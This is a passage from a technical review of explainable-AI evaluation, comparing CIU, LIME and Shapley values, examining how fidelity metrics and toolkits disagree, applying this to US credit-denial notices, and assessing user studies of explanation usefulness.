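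Främling thinks the run-to-run variance of Shapley values and LIME makes their explanations harder to trust and could be a major problem for uses such as credit decisions. His Shapley values were sampled estimates, but exact ones can be computed for all four of his models. The linear function needs only one multiplication per feature, and TreeExplainer can compute exact values for the other three, which are ensembles of decision trees. He left out such model-specific methods, which is fair in a comparison of model-agnostic tools, but with four features a model-agnostic program can also compute exact values by going through all 16 feature sets.

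Shapley explanations can be very stable when the values are computed exactly. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of explanations for four kinds of tree-based model on three business datasets. LIME scored between 0.52 and 0.83, lower than exact Shapley values in every case. Främling's finding still matters to anyone using the same sampling software, because its output does vary.

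He also timed the global calculations, in seconds:

| Model | Permutation importance | CI | Shapley values | Shapley time ÷ CI time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 1,460 | 713 | 27,786 | 39 |
| Non-linear function | 1,861 | 618 | 35,501 | 57 |
| Titanic | 203 | 6,463 | 15,009 | 2.3 |
| Adult | 1,291 | 3,314 | 25,111 | 7.6 |

CI was faster than Shapley values in every test, but Främling's claim of "orders of magnitude" is somewhat generous for the artificial functions and doesn't hold elsewhere. On the Titanic data, CI took less than half as long as Shapley values but 32 times as long as permutation importance, which can't explain individual cases. Despite the longer run time, the sampled Shapley values were not more precise than CI. Gender's global score varied by 0.013 between runs with Shapley values and by 0.005 with CI.

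### Errors in the Titanic and Adult results

Permutation importance, Shapley values and CI rank the Titanic features in nearly the same order, although Främling writes that all three agree. The first two put gender first, while CI puts class first, at 0.254 to gender's 0.236. The gap is almost three times its standard deviation, so it is unlikely to be noise.

The individual Titanic case is again an eight-year-old boy, with a 63.6% chance of survival. Främling concludes that Shapley values seem to over-emphasise his age, which has a value of 0.749. But the seven Shapley values in the table add up to 0.754. Exact Shapley values add up to the model's output minus its average output, which can't exceed 0.636 here because an average probability can't be negative. The values in the table are either on some other scale or far off as estimates, and either way they are poor evidence of over-emphasis.

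LIME gave the boy's gender the strongest influence, at −0.419. Främling and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that globally important features can hide locally important ones in LIME. That probably happened here, since gender matters a great deal for the passengers as a group, but age has a much higher CI than gender for this child.

The global scores differ much more on the Adult data, where the model predicts who earns over $50,000. The table shows the scores for five of the 12 features, in percent.

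| Feature | Permutation importance | CI | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 10.0 | 10.4 | 22.7 |
| Capital gain | 9.9 | 29.9 | 14.0 |
| Education | 8.9 | 12.0 | 17.8 |
| Capital loss | 8.2 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Race | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CI assigns 47% of the total importance to capital gains and losses, although most people in the dataset have neither. A large gain would change almost anyone's prediction, and CI measures that potential effect regardless of how often such gains occur. The LIME and Shapley value columns are more useful for understanding what the model relied on for most people.

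The permutation importance scores in the first column need adjusting before they are compared with the rest. Permutation importance gives race 7.6% while the other methods give it nothing, probably because the software divides the error after shuffling by the error before. A feature with no effect then scores 1 instead of 0 and still gets a share of the total after rescaling. If 1 were subtracted from each score before rescaling, marital status and capital gain would each have a little over a quarter of the total.

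Främling finds the high Shapley score for marital status difficult to explain. But permutation importance also ranks it first, and so does CI for the individual he chose, a 27-year-old with an 86% probability of earning over $50,000.

He describes that person's capital gain as among the best possible values and therefore the most important or influential feature. None of the four numbers in his table supports this. Capital gain has a CI of 0.241, compared with 0.520 for marital status, and its CU is only 0.218, its contextual influence −0.118 and its Shapley value −0.012. The person's probability is 86.3% in the text but 86.5% in the plot's caption, so the table and the plot may come from different runs. The case can't be used as evidence for or against any of the methods until someone reruns it.

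### Five methods on images

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared five methods that explain an image classifier by covering parts of the picture and recording how the output changes. The methods were CIU, LIME, SHAP, RISE (which averages the outputs of images in which a part stays visible) and PDA (which averages the drop when a part is covered). They kept only the formula each method uses to turn outputs into scores, then combined these formulas with different ways of dividing the image, choosing which parts to cover, and softening the edges of the covered areas.

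They tested over 300 combinations on 1,000 photographs and three neural networks, which took nearly a billion model runs. To score an explanation, they covered the image in steps, once starting with the least influential pixels and once starting with the most influential. The score is the average output in the first case minus the average output in the second, so higher is better. The table gives averages in percent, all with the same edge-softening filter.

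| Division of the image | Scores given to | CIU | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | Whole segments | 11.6 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Square grid | Single pixels | 14.4 | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Segments that follow colour | Whole segments | 15.7 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Segments that follow colour | Single pixels | 16.8 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

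Dividing the image by colour and scoring single pixels raised every method's average by at least 2.7 points. Within any row, the four methods other than CIU differ by at most 1.3.

CIU's lower averages don't show that it is worse. Pihlgren and Främling ran it only with samples that cover one segment at a time or all but one, at most 50 per image, while the other averages include runs with up to 8,000 samples. Where all five formulas used the same samples, they tied, at 13.3 for covering one segment and 14.9 for covering all but one. With so little information about each segment, all five ranked the segments in the same order. The study therefore couldn't have revealed an advantage for CIU either. It also left out joint importance, because the score requires a separate number for each segment.

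The choice of formula did matter in one setting. With 50 random samples, PDA and RISE scored 16.0, while LIME and SHAP scored only 6.8. This is probably because LIME and SHAP each fit a linear model with about 50 unknowns (a weight for every segment and a constant), so 50 samples leave none to spare for averaging out noise. With 400 samples, LIME scored 24.1 and RISE 22.9. The number of samples affected LIME's score more than the segmentation named in the title did.

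Pihlgren and Främling warn that comparing complete packages can lead people to credit a method for the effects of something else in its package. The warning applies equally to the 2021 and 2023 comparisons, which used a version of LIME that divides numerical features into quarters and a program that estimates Shapley values by sampling. A fairer design would treat numerical features the same way for every method and use enough samples for each method's scores to settle.

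### Tests by other groups

Researchers unconnected with Främling have seldom tested CIU, and the largest studies don't measure whether its explanations are correct. Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one behind LIME, used CIU, SHAP and four other tools to rank the features of 82 tree-based models built from 41 public datasets in *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?* On one large group of datasets, the tools' rankings mostly had little or no correlation with each other. On another, the correlations ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

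Low agreement shows that the tools can't all be ranking the same thing, but not which of them describes the model best. Some tools measure lost accuracy, while CI measures movement in the output, so they can disagree without either being wrong. The researchers used CI alone, wrongly reasoning that CU ranks features in the same order. In the three-course example, CI ranks the third course first because it carries half the credits, while CU ranks the second first because it has the best mark.

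*Explanations Based on Item Response Theory (eXirt)* (Ribeiro Filho, Cardoso and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, has the same limitation. It compares the rankings from their own method with those from the same six tools on 164 models. It lists CIU as a method without local explanations, although Främling designed CIU to explain single cases. *How Reliable and Stable are Explanations of XAI Methods?* (2024) marks CIU's global ranking as deprecated and CIU itself as incompatible with the study's software.

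*XAI for intrusion detection system* (Hariharan, Rejimol Robinson and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a direct test. It compared the accuracy, consistency and stability of CIU, LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, but only in one application, a model that detects attacks on computer networks.

There appear to be no independent tests of CIU from 2025 or 2026. Recent comparisons tend to choose from the same few methods, as *ProfileXAI* (2025) does with LIME, SHAP and Anchors. Främling released version 0.8 of the R package in June 2025 (the 2021 comparison used version 0.1.0), so a lack of software does not explain the absence of tests. An outside group could start with the 2023 non-linear function, for which anyone can calculate the right answer under each method's definition, and add a term that multiplies two inputs. Every term in the original function depends on a single input, so Främling's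 test did not cover the interactions that single-feature CI can miss.

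## Checking whether the benchmark itself can be trusted

A faulty metric can rank explanation methods incorrectly even if the tester chose the data and weights carefully. Some checks take little extra work, such as scoring a few meaningless explanations, comparing the metric with others meant to measure the same property, and repeating the ranking with other software, datasets and random seeds.

### Scoring meaningless explanations

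A fidelity metric should at least give a real explanation a better score than a random one. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) turns this idea into a number called diagnosticity:

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v)$$

Here $u\succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than explanation $v$, and $u\succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ scores $u$ as more faithful. Usually nobody knows which of two ordinary explanations is more faithful, so the study uses random explanations as the worse ones. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. With 100 pairs, it would score between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time, so a score of 0.58 isn't good evidence that a metric works.

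Random explanations won't expose every fault. Xu-Darme and colleagues also tried the two fake methods that got perfect Lipschitz ratios on metrics for other properties. One of them marks almost the whole photograph as important. It got a perfect score on average drop, a fidelity metric that hides the pixels marked unimportant and measures how far the model's output falls, because it left almost no pixels to hide. The same method came last of nine on the deletion test.

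The other fake method highlights the centre of every photograph. Its maps matched people's gaze more closely than those of five of the seven real methods, because the main object in these photographs is usually in the middle. Anyone who scores plausibility on images should therefore include a fake method like this one.

A tester can also try a metric on cases with a known answer, as Rawal and colleagues did with PGI and PGU. Stefanowski describes experiments by Guidotti in which high fidelity did not reliably indicate correctness. As the number of features grew, rule-based methods failed to find all the features in the true rules.

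### Comparing metrics for the same property

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran 17 explanation methods on photographs, medical scans and 3D shapes, and ranked them with 20 metrics of fidelity, stability and complexity. They tested whether each method's ranks under different metrics were closer together than random ranks would be.

On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP and two related methods. For four others, including DeepLIFT and input × gradient, they agreed in about 27% of cases, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The choice of metric therefore has little effect on Kernel SHAP's rank but could determine DeepLIFT's.

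Changing the dataset or the type of network hardly affected how much the metrics disagreed, so a tester can't expect more datasets to solve the problem. Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods separately on each metric, then reporting both the average rank and the spread. The average alone can't distinguish a method that dependably ranks fifth from one that alternates between first and ninth.

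Agreement between metrics can also be misleading. The three complexity metrics in the study agreed almost perfectly, yet Klein and colleagues suspect that all three are wrong for large images. Each metric treats every pixel separately, so a map with one compact highlighted region can count as more complex than a map of scattered dots.

Metrics sometimes disagree because of noise. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, compared the rankings from several fidelity metrics. Infidelity and monotonicity didn't correlate with any of the others. They also didn't reliably separate the explanation methods, which suggests that they measured very little in that setting.

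The problem also affects explanations written in words. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness metrics gave opposite results for an average of 48% of the explanations in one question-answering dataset, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips.

A tester who compares only a few methods should be careful with these checks, because rankings can agree by chance. Two random rankings of three methods are identical one time in six. With five methods, this happens one time in 120.

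### Changing the toolkit, dataset or seed

Two programs can produce very different scores for metrics with the same name. In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, a 2023 survey of 17 toolkits, Le, Nauta and colleagues calculated infidelity (lower is better) for three explanations of one handwritten digit. They used the original code and three toolkits, all with default settings.

| Software | Integrated gradients | GradientShap | Plain gradients |
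|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

The toolkits give different infidelity scores because they alter the image in different ways by default. All four rank the methods in the same order, but the gaps between methods vary widely. Plain gradients score 216 times as high as integrated gradients in Quantus and only 1.3 times as high in Captum. If a benchmark adds infidelity to other scores, the choice of toolkit could change which method ranks first overall.

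Le and colleagues conclude that scores are comparable only within one toolkit and ask researchers to report the toolkit's version and settings. The matching order is encouraging but weak evidence, since it comes from one image and three methods.

To check whether the winner depends on a single dataset, the tester can leave out one dataset at a time and see whether the winner changes. To check whether it depends on the seed, the tester can repeat the whole benchmark with a new seed, including training the model. If the true gap between two methods equals its standard error, a repeat will rank them in the wrong order about 16% of the time. If the gap is twice the standard error, this falls to about 2%.

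People can build a biased model so that LIME and SHAP don't reveal its bias. A benchmark that includes no models built to hide bias can't show whether an explanation method would expose that bias.

### When metrics rank explanations in opposite orders

Even metrics that pass these checks can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They use one small model to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all conflict in this way.

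The model has four features and gives an output of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table gives the scores of three explanations of that output.

| Explanation | Feature scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
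| P | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Q | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| R | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. P exactly matches the four single-feature drops, so its infidelity is zero. But the output is just 1 when only features 1 and 2 remain. P therefore scores poorly on sufficiency, and R has the best comprehensiveness because removing its top two features leaves that pair.

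The proof shows that such conflicts are possible but not how often they happen, and its model depends heavily on combinations of features. Klein and colleagues' results are better evidence that disagreement is common for real models.

Shanklin and colleagues explain these conflicts by dividing a fidelity metric into three components:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

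Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ is the input and $s$ is the model's score. The comparisons, $\nu$, determine which altered inputs the tester tries. The assessment, $\ell$, determines what counts as a good response from the model. The aggregation, $\mathcal{A}$, combines the results into one number. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form, including these four:

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
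|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The predicted change should match the real one | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Pairs each drop in output with the sum of the replaced features' scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | The output should fall | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the top features kept | The output should stay high | Average |

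The framework doesn't cover retraining tests such as ROAR.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, metrics differ because "faithful" doesn't fully specify what to test. If a bank tells Ana that "income and debt" explain why it refused her, she could take this to mean that the decision depended on those two features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough to cause it, which sufficiency tests. The tester has to decide which reading matters for the people who will use the explanation.

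### Choosing the reasons in a US credit-denial notice

When a US lender refuses credit, the law requires it to give the applicant the principal reasons. Under official guidance, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, but the duty remains.

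Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and other researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 for choosing the reasons:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as a reference.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability that is higher for riskier applicants.
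4. Name the factors with the largest shares in the notice.

For notices of a fixed length, the bank's procedure always picks the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation. This metric replaces sets of the applicant's factors with the reference values, using Kernel SHAP's weights, and correlates the drop in the applicant's score with the share of the notice's factors that were replaced. A benchmark that used this metric would therefore always rank the bank's procedure first, so it couldn't provide independent evidence for the procedure.

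The setting does help with the choice of reference. The lender has to explain in the notice why it refused this applicant instead of approving them, and the notice is meant to help people see where they fell short. Both are reasons to compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified. One of the two methods in the official guidance makes this comparison, using applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

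Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. The choice of reference can change the main reason. Suppose each $1,000 of debt adds 0.1 to the log-odds and each missed payment adds 0.5, and an applicant owes $12,000 and has missed two payments. Compared with someone who owes $10,000 and has missed none, missed payments account for 1.0 and debt for 0.2. If the reference applicant instead owes $1,000, debt accounts for 1.1 and becomes the main reason.

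The argument for a borderline reference is good but not conclusive, because the guidance's other method compares the applicant with the average of all applicants.

The setting leaves open how to treat factors that act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

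Two ordinary fidelity metrics also choose different notices here:

| Notice | Total Shapley value | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Late payments and credit use | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |

The notice that scores higher on comprehensiveness would help the applicant more, but measuring the effect of correcting factors isn't always better. If either of two bad factors were enough for a penalty, correcting only one wouldn't remove it, so a ranking based on single corrections would give neither factor any weight. Single-feature CI does the same at the bank that requires both high income and low debt.

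Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule for such cases and leave the assessment and aggregation for later work. Their analysis is most useful for showing that a lender must separately justify how it treats joint effects and which reference it chooses.

### Different questions or unreliable metrics

Other researchers see the disagreement as a sign that the metrics don't work. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, who in 2025 judged some fidelity metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues also cite Tomsett and others, who in 2020 applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for image explanations and found that the metrics didn't measure the same notion of fidelity. In 2025, Azzolin and others questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for some models that work on graphs.

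The finding by Tomsett and others fits both views, since metrics that measure different things should give different results. A tester can tell the two explanations apart by repeating the measurement with all three components fixed. If the ranking of the methods changes, the metric is too noisy for that comparison. If each metric gives the same ranking every time but the two rankings differ, the metrics are probably measuring different things. The toolkits measured different things under one name, because their default comparisons differed.

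The three-part framework can't identify a bad metric by itself, since even the backwards fidelity formula in the malnutrition study fits it. The formula's comparisons replace the top features, its assessment gives a higher score when the output stays the same, and its aggregation is an average. Writing out these components does make the mistake easy to notice, because replacing the most important features should change the output.

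*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form for documenting metrics. For each metric, researchers would report the property it measures, the evidence that it works, and its relationship to similar metrics. When metrics disagree, they would state which property they prioritize and why.

### LIME, SHAP and CIU with 60 users

A reliable metric can still fail to predict whether an explanation helps anyone. Knapič, Främling and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and CIU in a user study in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (2021).

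The 60 participants were mostly graduates without medical training. They judged whether each of 16 images of the gut showed bleeding. They then judged the same images again with regions highlighted by one of the three methods, with 20 people assigned to each method.

| | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without explanations, out of 16 | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Correct with explanations, out of 16 | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
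| Explanations correctly judged right or wrong, out of 12 | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
| Satisfaction, from 0 to 5 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |

None of the methods significantly improved people's decisions. CIU came closest, with a gain of 0.60 images and a p-value of 0.158, but even that gain could have come from seeing the images a second time. But the analysis treated the two rounds as if different people had done them, and comparing each person's two rounds might have detected a smaller effect.

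The CIU group did better at spotting wrong explanations than the LIME and SHAP groups. The p-value against LIME is 0.018 in the table of tests but 0.120 in the text, which describes the difference as insignificant. The text probably repeats the p-value from another comparison, since 0.120 is also the p-value for the CIU and LIME groups' decisions about bleeding. The difference from SHAP was not significant (p = 0.073).

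This result favours CIU but doesn't show that CIU described the model more accurately. Participants could spot a wrong explanation if it highlighted the wrong part of the gut, regardless of what the model had used. The methods also displayed their results differently. SHAP showed evidence for and against bleeding in two colours, and its users took about 23 minutes to finish the study, compared with about 16 for the other groups.

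Satisfaction did not reliably predict performance. More satisfied SHAP users made more correct decisions, but more satisfied LIME users made fewer. People's preferences also vary between tasks. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), participants found LIME more helpful than SHAP. The group with no explanations rated the experience highest, at 3.95 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for LIME.

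### Eight kinds of Shapley value and 3,735 decisions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested directly whether benchmark scores predict people's reactions. It compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in missing features. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets, including real financial transactions. They decided whether each case involved a risk, and the screen looked the same whichever version of Shapley values they saw.

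The table shows four of the versions. Insertion is a fidelity score, and the other columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Clarity is relative to the average explanation, while confidence and accuracy are relative to having no explanation.

| What replaces a missing feature | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
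| Values from similar cases | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Values from cases with a chosen model output | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The two versions with the best insertion scores were the ones people found least clear. Stability didn't predict clarity either. The most stable version, which fills in missing features with random values from their whole range, had below-average clarity.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then checked the pattern case by case, allowing for differences in difficulty and experience. None of the usual metrics was associated with higher clarity or confidence. They also report that people were less confident when an explanation concentrated on fewer features, which counts against the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use.

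No version reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The researchers warn that this could lead to automation bias, where people trust a computer's advice too readily. The warning is reasonable because a fraud analyst who is more confident but no more accurate may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

The claim to have "proved" that the metrics are unrelated to usefulness is too strong. Clarity and confidence aren't the same as usefulness, and the insertion test wasn't designed to predict them. Also, all eight versions were Shapley values, so the study can't show whether people would do equally well with a random explanation.

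The accuracy results are imprecise too. For the clearest version, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without explanations, their accuracy with this version could be from 76% to 87%. Splitting the 3,735 reviews evenly among the eight versions and the control would give about 415 each, but reliably detecting a rise from 80% to 85% would take about 900 independent decisions in each group.

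A bank that runs its own test should therefore plan for that many decisions and include plenty of cases where the model is wrong. Those cases show whether an explanation helps analysts catch the model's mistakes or makes them more willing to accept those mistakes.
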